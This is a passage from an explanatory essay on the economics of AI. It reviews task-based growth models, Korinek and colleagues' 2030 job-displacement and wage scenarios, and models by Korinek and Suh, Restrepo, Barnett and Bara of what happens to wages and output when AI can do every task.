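Few studies estimate σ directly for tasks. The value of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use goes back to a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations, while other work based on occupations has found values above one. Jones and Tonetti argue for 0.3, based on evidence about how easily firms replace labor with capital. One review of many studies put the average elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits for σ, because firms can also change which tasks machines do, which raises the measured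 elasticity.

Computers provide good separate evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on computing as it got cheaper. That share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though firms gave computers many new tasks over the same period, which should have pushed it up.

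This evidence is weaker support for any exact value of the elasticity. Computers could not do most of the tasks that people did in the years it covers, and general-purpose AI might let firms reorganize production in ways they could not before. A forecaster should therefore show results for a range of elasticities, perhaps 0.3 to 0.7.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to work out where American productivity growth came from. They divide it as follows:

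TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (growth in machines' productivity − growth in people's productivity).

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. The calculation includes the capital share because faster improvement in machines helps only with the tasks machines do.

Nobody can observe the baseline growth rate directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. Between 1950 and 2023, labor productivity in US private business, adjusted for changes in the labor share, grew 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributed to this growth by letting the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, the concentration of workers accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points of annual growth, which leaves a baseline of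 about −0.1 percent.

TFP grew 1.2 percent a year in that period, and capital received 35 percent of income on average. Machines' productivity must therefore have grown at least 3.6 points a year faster than people's. In the individual industries Jones and Tonetti studied, the gap ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. They find it plausible that people's productivity grew slowly, since a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

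A firm gains almost nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches just when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterward, because the machine keeps improving when the worker would not have. An evaluation of AI in the first year after a firm adopts it could therefore miss most of the eventual benefit.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of TFP growth through 2023 would not have happened. As machines improved at the tasks they already did, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost zero, compared with an actual 42 percent. Further improvement would then have added almost nothing to output. The same would happen with AI that got much better at a fixed set of tasks, so a growth forecast needs to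 track both how many new tasks AI can do and how well it does the old ones.

The weak point is the estimated rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

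The results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found a gap of at least 5 points. By March they had changed the elasticity to 0.3, and they still called the numbers preliminary. The conclusion that growth depends on automating more tasks is more reliable than the estimated size of the gap.

### Projections and the case for faster growth

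Jones and Tonetti extend the model into the future by letting automation speed up the discovery of new ideas, which then leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern seen in private business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. The results for the next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them.

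They also model an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Around 2060, income in the model becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer applies at that point. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, presents a newer version of this case in which growth reaches 13 percent.

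The main argument for the slower path is historical. As Conversable Economist recounts, US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, and electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could do the same.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that a model fitted to the past can settle the matter. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together, but companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI specifically. And it treats human labor as the only alternative to ordinary capital, although firms might be able to invest in "digital workers" and expand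 that workforce as fast as they can build them. These are reasons to expect faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do, but Coey doesn't estimate how much faster, and admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than modeling them.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives a more specific reply, predicting growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It accepts that bottlenecks will remain but expects them to be inputs such as energy instead of human labor. The elasticity would then matter much less, because human labor, which improves slowly, would no longer limit total output. The prediction depends on robots being able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused dementia patient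 through the night, for at least several decades.

Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress, and cites METR's time horizons as a sign that the old trend has broken. The horizons are strong evidence about software but much weaker for wiring or nursing, which METR does not test. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to when such robots arrive, and expects Jones and Tonetti's model to produce much faster growth with the earlier date.

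## Calculating job losses and wages from partial coverage

To forecast output, an economist needs to know how much work AI does and how much cheaper it makes that work. To forecast job losses, the economist also needs to know what happens to the people who did that work. Some keep their tasks and do them with AI's help, some move to newly created tasks, and some have to look for a job in another occupation. Korinek and colleagues combine all of this in one model of the US economy up to the start of 2030.

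Anthropic published the paper in September 2026. The company sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect the technology to be. But the paper's assumptions are public, and readers can change them and see the results in *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's online tool based on the model.

In this model, AI that is not general can displace many workers. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI still can't perform 50% of all tasks in 2030, including all physical work, yet cognitive occupations have lost more than a fifth of their jobs. In the most cautious scenario, they have lost half a percent of their jobs, and differences in AI capability explain only part of the gap between the two scenarios.

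### The model's inputs

In the model, AI can affect tasks only in cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs. These employ 62 percent of American workers. The remaining 38 percent work in other occupations, such as construction and food preparation.

| Input (values for 2030) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
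| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Strength of a job search outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of unfilled need that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The share of tasks AI affects is the model's version of task coverage, weighted by wages. Multiplying it by diffusion gives the share of the economy's work that involves AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The automation share is the part of that work in which AI replaces the worker, and the rest is augmentation. The sixth row measures how hard it is to change occupation. At 17 percent, an unemployed accountant is about a sixth as likely to find work outside the cognitive group as someone who already belongs to the other group.

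All three scenarios also use the same values for how much extra capital investors supply when its rental price rises and how slowly wages in cognitive occupations adjust.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. By observed exposure, the measure based on how people use Claude, 14 percent of tasks were affected, and surveys of firms suggest diffusion of about 10 percent. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. By 2030, that share would have to grow about threefold for the modest scenario, ninefold for the substantial one and twentyfold for the extreme one.

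The other inputs also have some basis in data. About half of conversations in Claude's app look like automation, as does about three quarters of use by businesses that connect their software to Claude. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half the rate at which tasks were automated over the next three decades. The extreme scenario's value of zero has no precedent in those data. The 2030 values are all assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

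### Three scenarios for 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work involving AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
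| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, unemployment would be at ordinary levels and growth would be faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labor share, however, would fall almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would exceed the annual peak of just under 10 percent reached after the 2008 financial crisis.

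In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI. Their share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, but GDP rises by 32.4 percent, so their income equals 59.8 percent of GDP without AI (0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598). The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but about 8 percent fewer people earn a wage.

Within that total, cognitive workers together earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Owners of capital earn 81 percent more. Keeping cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP, about as much as the US government spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

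The extreme scenario is also the least likely on economic grounds. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, close to the substantial scenario. Some of the economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data showed.

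### Net displacement

In the model, net displacement (the work people lose to machines minus the new work they gain) is

(1 − new-task ratio) × automation share × share of work involving AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Automation share | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 1 − new-task ratio | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Net displacement | 1% | 7% | 27% |

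Net displacement is 27 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Broader coverage accounts for a factor of only 2.5, since AI affects 50 percent of tasks instead of 20. The rest comes from higher diffusion (a factor of 3), a higher automation share (1.8), and the absence of new tasks (2).

If the two scenarios swap coverage figures, AI that affects half of all tasks but keeps the modest scenario's other inputs displaces 2.5 percent of human work. AI that affects a fifth of all tasks, with the extreme scenario's other inputs, displaces 10.8 percent, more than four times as much.

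The AI in the extreme scenario is arguably close to general already. It affects half of all tasks, which amounts to 80 percent of cognitive work, and Anthropic thinks reaching this point by 2030 would probably require AI that improves itself. This AI would meet a definition of general AI that requires "most" non-physical work, but not the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, which requires 90 percent in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI that affects a fifth of all tasks reaches only a third of cognitive work, so it would meet neither standard.

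The share of jobs lost is smaller than the share of work AI takes over. If all human work before AI is 100 units, 62 are cognitive and 38 are not. In the extreme scenario, AI takes 27 of the cognitive units, which leaves 35 cognitive units and 38 others, or 73 in total. Once workers spread evenly over the remaining work, cognitive occupations employ 35/73 of them, or 48 percent, down from 62 percent. These occupations have lost about 22 percent of their jobs, close to the full simulation's 21.5 percent, although AI took over 43 percent of their work. The remaining cognitive workers keep their jobs because demand for the cognitive work that only people can do rises as the economy grows richer.

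If AI affects a fifth of all tasks, the same calculation gives a loss of about 7 percent of cognitive jobs, or 4 to 5 percent of all jobs. In the United States, with roughly 160 million workers, that would be about 7 million jobs. AI that is far from general could therefore displace many people, but only if firms used it for most of what it could do, mostly to replace workers, and no new tasks appeared. If one new task appeared for every two that AI automated, as in recent decades, net displacement would be half as large.

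Augmentation also releases some workers because, as with the builder's drill, extra demand uses up only part of the time saved. In this model, it uses up half. These workers add 0.3 percentage points to the 1 percent in the modest scenario and 1.2 points to the 27 percent in the extreme one.

Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. A higher elasticity would help those occupations, because demand for augmented work would grow by more than the time saved. But even with an elasticity of 2, cognitive employment falls in every scenario under the model's first-order formula. For the reviewers to be right, there would have to be much more augmentation than the scenarios assume, or many more new tasks.

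### Changing occupation

Displacement causes less unemployment when people move faster to growing occupations. In the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to about 2.3 percent of the labor force, but unemployment rises by only 0.8 percentage points, so other occupations have absorbed about two thirds of the loss. In the extreme scenario, the lost jobs equal about 13 percent of the labor force, and other occupations have absorbed little more than a third of them.

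Korinek and colleagues used US employment records from 2010 to 2019 to estimate how hard it is to move between the two groups of occupations. Among unemployed people who found work, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations found it in the other group, and 11 percent of those from the other group found it in cognitive occupations. If both groups face the same disadvantage when searching outside their own group, these figures imply that such a search is 17 percent as effective as one inside it. The modest scenario uses this value.

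This value could be too high for workers displaced by AI, for two reasons. First, sales and office workers switched groups 28 percent of the time, but managers and professionals only 10 percent, which implies a value of about 9 percent for managers and professionals. Second, people looking for work outside their group in those years were not competing with millions of others doing the same. The other two scenarios use 8 and 4 percent to reflect these concerns, but nobody can estimate these values precisely until AI has displaced a significant share of workers.

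Jobs can disappear without many layoffs. In normal times, 7 to 8 percent of cognitive workers in the model leave their jobs each year. Firms in the substantial scenario could cut 3.9 percent of these jobs over three and a half years just by not replacing everyone who left. Unemployment would still rise, because people who left would find fewer openings.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) says he thinks the model makes this adjustment look too hard. In the model, everyone who changes groups must pass through unemployment. Tabarrok points out that an accountant can retire and a young person can train as a nurse instead of an accountant, so the workforce shifts without either of them losing a job. This is a fair criticism over ten years or more, but Tabarrok accepts that it makes little difference by 2030. It also applies less when change is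 fast, because retirement could cover much of a 4 percent decline but only a small part of a 21.5 percent decline over the same few years.

### When wages fall

When AI takes over the $30 contract review from the earlier example and does it for $20, the lawyer loses $30 of income and the economy saves $10. If AI does it for $29, the lawyer still loses $30, but the economy saves only $1. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it takes work away from people but saves this little.

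So-so automation alone does not lower the average wage in the model. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, the whole saving from automation, however small, goes into wages. But firms that automate need data centers and equipment, and if builders can't keep up with demand, rental prices rise and owners of capital collect more on everything they rent out. If that extra amount exceeds the saving from automation, the average wage falls below what it would have been without AI.

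For small changes, the average wage rises only if the elasticity of capital supply is greater than

[ s_K − σ + ψ · ( (1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ) ) ] / s_L.

Here s_K and s_L are the initial shares of income going to capital and labor (0.4 and 0.6), σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, ψ is the automation share, ρ is the new-task ratio, and *a* is the saving per task on a logarithmic scale. The elasticity of capital supply is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises 1 percent.

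With the substantial scenario's inputs, wages rise if this elasticity is above about 1.3, and Korinek and colleagues assume it is 3. If AI cut the cost of each task by only 10 percent instead of 36, the elasticity would have to be above 8 for wages to rise, so at the assumed value of 3 the average wage would fall.

The formula is too optimistic when AI has large effects. For the extreme scenario it puts the requirement at just under 1, yet the full simulation has wages falling by 9.2 percent when the elasticity is exactly 1. That simulation is one of the paper's checks on its assumption about capital:

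| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial | Labor share, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labor share, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | 55.1% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 (used in the scenarios) | +2.1% | 56.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +3.7% | 56.5% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | 57.0% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

Whether the average worker gains or loses therefore depends on a number unrelated to what AI can do. The value of 3 is half of an existing estimate for the very long run, but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. The argument for using 3 is that AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance with capital from around the world. Shortages of chips or electricity would be a reason to use a lower value.

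A mixed case in the paper shows what could happen if moderately capable AI arrived in bad conditions. It takes coverage, diffusion and savings from the substantial scenario, so AI affects less than half of cognitive work. It takes the automation share, the lack of new tasks and the difficulty of changing occupation from the extreme scenario, and sets the elasticity of capital supply to 1. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower by 4.3 percent of GDP, about 7 percent of what they would have earned. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. Workers as a group do worse than in the extreme scenario, although the AI is much less capable.

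### Lower pay or fewer jobs

When demand for cognitive work falls, employers can cut pay, cut jobs or do some of both. The model controls this with a number for wage rigidity, which is the share of the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would employ everyone that is still left after a year. At 0.5, half of the gap closes in a year. At 0.9, closing half of it takes about seven years. In the extreme scenario, the choice matters a great deal:

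| Wage rigidity | Cognitive wages | Cognitive jobs | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully flexible) | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 (used in the scenarios) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.75 | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

The AI is the same in every row. If wages are fully flexible, unemployment is lower than it would be without AI, and the only sign of harm is that cognitive workers earn 42 percent less. If wages are rigid, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, but those who still have jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI. The unemployment rate alone is therefore a poor measure of displacement.

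Economists disagree about the right value for wage rigidity. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in a job, which suggests a rigidity near 0.9. But people who lose a job and find another typically take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent, so their wages are much more flexible. The value of 0.5 is a compromise, based partly on pay cuts becoming more common in the crises of 2009 and 2020. The choice matters less in the substantial scenario, where raising the rigidity from 0.5 to 0.9 raises overall unemployment only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

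### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The survey asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, ranging from routine business emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and how much people would use it. It also asked how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The survey did not ask for forecasts of unemployment or GDP. Instead, the researchers converted each person's answers into model inputs and ran the model.

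The median answers were that AI would be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and that people would use it for 40 percent of what it could do. About half of that use would be automation, and a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times. The outcomes calculated for the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030 are close to the substantial scenario. In the median outcome, GDP is 8.6 percent higher than without AI, cognitive employment is down 4.2 percent and unemployment is 4.6 percent. The fall in cognitive employment ranges from 1 to 9 percent in the middle half of responses.

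The coverage figure depends heavily on how the survey worded the question. The median cognitive worker's answers about a list of eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When the survey asked workers about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent, which would put coverage of the whole economy at about 17 percent, below even the modest scenario. The task list is short and somewhat arbitrary, but people may also underestimate what AI can do in their own jobs, so the true share of cognitive work could be anywhere between the two estimates.

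Fear of job loss is more common than these medians suggest. In an earlier survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64 percent feared AI would eliminate jobs, the most common fear in every state. The two results are compatible because even 4.6 percent unemployment can include many people who lost a career.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is probably robotics. Workers as a group break even in the extreme scenario only because pay rises by a third in jobs that AI cannot do. If robots could do much of the construction, driving and cleaning, demand for those workers would fall too, and displaced office workers would have far fewer jobs to move into. The model stops at 2030 largely for this reason, so its results are a poor guide to the 2030s even if all its other assumptions are right.

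The model also has no recessions. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to more job losses. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) lists this among the model's main gaps, along with financial turmoil. The omission matters little when unemployment is 4.6 percent but could matter a lot at 11.9 percent, so the extreme scenario probably understates unemployment for the AI it describes. The model also leaves out the demand created by building data centers, which would tend to lower unemployment.

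Policy could change the results in either direction. Political opposition to data centers could slow diffusion and therefore displacement, but it would also make capital scarcer, which is bad for wages. Governments could compensate people who lose out. Tabarrok notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, during a contraction. That shows a government can act quickly, but the extreme scenario would require more than three times as much, 9 percent of GDP, for years.

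Compensation could also be hard to fund. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that labor taxes may raise less money just when the need for redistribution is greatest. This problem arises in the mixed case with scarce capital, where wages shrink while the economy grows, but not in the extreme scenario, where total labor income holds steady.

The model is a poor guide to what happens to individual workers, because everyone in a group earns the same wage. A programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an experienced electrician's pay. In the extreme scenario that pay is a third higher than it would have been without AI, so the model makes changing occupation look much better than it would be for most people. The single wage also hides differences among cognitive workers. After computers took over the routine work of Autor and Thompson's two groups of clerks, one group's pay rose and the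 other's fell. An average fall of 11.5 percent in cognitive wages could likewise include some professionals who earn more than ever and others whose skills have lost most of their value.

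## What changes when AI can do every task

When AI can do only part of human work, the people it displaces can move to tasks it cannot do, which is largely why wages hold up in the 2030 scenarios. If AI could do every task, displaced workers would have no other tasks to move to. In two economic models of this case, workers' share of income shrinks toward zero if the number of machines keeps growing. The models differ more in how they reach that result, and in one of them wages collapse well before AI can do every task.

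### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in O*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank these pieces by complexity, which they take to be the amount of computing a machine needs for each one. Machines can do everything below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. In this view, new occupations don't protect workers for good. Prompt engineering, for example, was a new job made up of old pieces, such as reading an answer and deciding whether to try again.

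Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor. A unit of either gets the same amount of work done. If machines do all the tasks they can, each of those tasks gets *K*/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Workers earn more than machines as long as labor is spread more thinly than capital, which means

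*K/L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

When Φ passes that point, some people have to work on tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns. The elasticity of substitution doesn't change that point.

In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and σ is 0.2. The model's formulas give these results, with the wage and output before any automation both set to 1:

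| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 91% to 100% | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drops by 85 percent before they can do 92 percent. Automating the remaining tasks changes nothing unless the amount of capital also changes. Investment delays this drop. With twenty units of capital instead of ten, the wage would not reach its floor until machines could do 95 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to the building of new capital.

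These percentages include work that machines took over long ago. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. With that much capital, the wage hits its floor when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. To reach that point, AI would have to take over 54 percent of the tasks people still do. Output would rise 31 percent and wages would fall 64 percent. Wages would fall less if more capital were built in the meantime, and the size of the fall also depends on the assumption that a unit of capital is as productive as a unit of labor at every automated task. This AI would meet a definition that required "most" human tasks, but not one that required all of them.

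Korinek and Suh simulate four paths in which people do invest:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise about as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
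| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows about 2 percent a year under business as usual and eventually 18 percent a year in the two AGI scenarios. The AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, because the brain's computing power is finite. The business-as-usual scenario assumes no such limit, so some work always remains for people.

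Even if people never run out of tasks, wages may collapse if automation is too fast. With the parameters in these simulations, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still rise, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share shrank by only 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. If AI kept halving the share every three years, it would shrink by more than 18 percent a year.

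After a bout of automation, wages recover because some tasks still need people, and new capital eventually makes those people scarce again. If machines could do every task, no amount of investment would bring wages back, because each new machine would compete with workers at everything they do.

### Output when compute can replace anyone

Restrepo defines AGI as AI that can do every task with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, otherwise its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy and moving goods. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and judicial work as examples.

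If compute grows without limit, AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Output then becomes a simple sum of what compute and people contribute. The argument is easiest when all work is bottleneck work. Let αᵢ be the compute needed to replicate an hour of human work on task *i*. With *Lᵢ* hours of labor and *Qᵢ* units of compute, the amount of the task that gets done is

*xᵢ* = *Lᵢ* + *Qᵢ*/αᵢ.

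1. An hour of human work on task *i* frees αᵢ units of compute for other uses, so it is worth the same as αᵢ extra units of compute.
2. Firms can move compute between tasks, so output depends only on the total, *Q* + Σ αᵢ*Lᵢ*.
3. Doubling this total doubles the amount of every task, and therefore doubles output. Output must be a fixed multiple of it: *Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ αᵢ*Lᵢ*).
4. People contribute most by doing whichever of their tasks has the highest α.

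The wage is then *A* times α, the value of the compute that the worker saves.

Suppose an economy has ten workers and two tasks, bookkeeping and nursing. Replicating an hour of bookkeeping takes one unit of compute, and replicating an hour of nursing takes four. Each unit of output requires an hour of both tasks, so producing it with AI alone takes five units of compute, and *A*, the output per unit of compute, is 0.2.

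| What AI can do | Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Bookkeeping only | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Both tasks | 100 | 28 | 0.8 | 29% |
| Both tasks | 1,000 | 208 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Both tasks | 10,000 | 2,008 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

While AI can do only the bookkeeping, all ten people work as nurses and earn the economy's whole income, because nursing limits output. Once AI can also nurse, output almost triples but wages fall by a fifth. Adding more compute after that raises output but not wages.

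Full coverage is an abrupt threshold in this example because plenty of compute was already available when AI learned the last task. If AI could have done both tasks from the start and compute had arrived slowly, the wage would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 without ever falling. Restrepo proves that, in the general case too, total wages rise smoothly when compute is the scarce factor, but individual wages can drop suddenly when know-how is the scarce factor.

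There is some evidence that compute is scarce now. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. But AI failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index even with ample time and money, so a lack of know-how still limits AI in much other work. The transition could be smooth in some occupations and sudden in others.

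Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, where "before" means an economy with no compute. Any group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the market cannot pay workers as a whole less than that. The floor in Korinek and Suh's example of wage collapse is also the wage in an economy without machines, so workers could lose 85 percent of their peak pay without contradicting either result.

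Wages can keep growing if AI also does research. In Restrepo's extended model, new technology makes compute and people more productive by the same proportion, so wages rise with productivity. Labor's share of income still goes to zero because the amount of compute is also growing.

### What comparative advantage protects

Many economists expect people to keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives an example. In an hour-long doctor's appointment, a unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same unit could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human doctor gets the work.

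This argument correctly predicts that people can find work, but it doesn't show that their pay keeps up with the economy. As compute grows, firms do more engineering, and each additional piece of it is worth less relative to medicine. Eventually a unit of compute earns the same in both fields, and firms use AI for medical appointments too. The human doctor, who does a fifth as much medical work as a unit of compute, then earns a fifth of its price.

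Restrepo makes the same point in terms of trade. If people did some bottleneck tasks and AI did the others, output from the AI tasks would grow while output from the human tasks stayed fixed, and the economy would gain by moving compute into the human tasks. In David Ricardo's theory of trade, a country much larger than its partner may likewise produce both goods and set their relative price.

Noahpinion replies that the value of AI's best alternative use rises without limit as society gets richer. In Restrepo's basic model, that value instead settles at *A*, because each extra unit of compute goes to the same mix of tasks. In the nurse example, the price of compute stays at 0.2 even when there is a hundred times as much of it. Noahpinion's conclusion is more likely to hold if something limits compute without limiting people, so the blog favors some restrictions on data centers' use of land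 and energy.

Wages stay above zero because human work saves some compute, and compute is never free. But wages could still be too low to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage does not rule this out. AI and people both need land and energy, which investment cannot expand indefinitely. In Barnett's model, if land receives 10 percent of income and both capital and the number of workers, including AI workers, grow a thousandfold, wages would halve unless technology improved.

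Barnett expects technology to outweigh this effect for years, but not forever, and guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Korinek and Suh find a similar effect when they add a fixed resource with a 10 percent share to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about 10 years, even though some human tasks always remain. Restrepo concedes that the guarantee on wages fails if other resources are scarce, but expects AGI to help expand them. Low wages may not lead to poverty if people have income from capital or the government.

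### Physical work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people do without effort, such as walking over rough ground, are often harder for machines than arithmetic or logic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this to Restrepo's model by making physical tasks require far more compute. Bara assumes that physical work always receives a fixed share of spending. If AI can never do some essential part of that work, labor's share of income settles at that fixed share instead of zero.

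In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income stays positive only if AI can't do some essential task or compute stops growing. The model already allows tasks to differ in how much compute they require, and if compute keeps growing, any finite requirement, however large, only delays automation.

In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute per hour as cognitive work, and receives half of all spending. AI can replace all cognitive workers after 11.5 years and all physical workers after 92. These dates are unreliable. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second but enters it in the example as 10²² per year. Correcting this error cuts the 92 years to about 6. The example also has only about 500,000 workers, and using the world workforce of 3.5 billion raises the corrected figure to about 50 years. Each tenfold error in the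 compute needed per hour of physical work moves the date for replacing all physical workers by 11.5 years.

Physical workers may earn more than the fixed share of spending implies. If σ is below one, spending shifts toward whatever remains scarce, so physical workers' share of income would rise toward 100 percent, as the nurses' share did before AI could do nursing work.

### Work that people want from people

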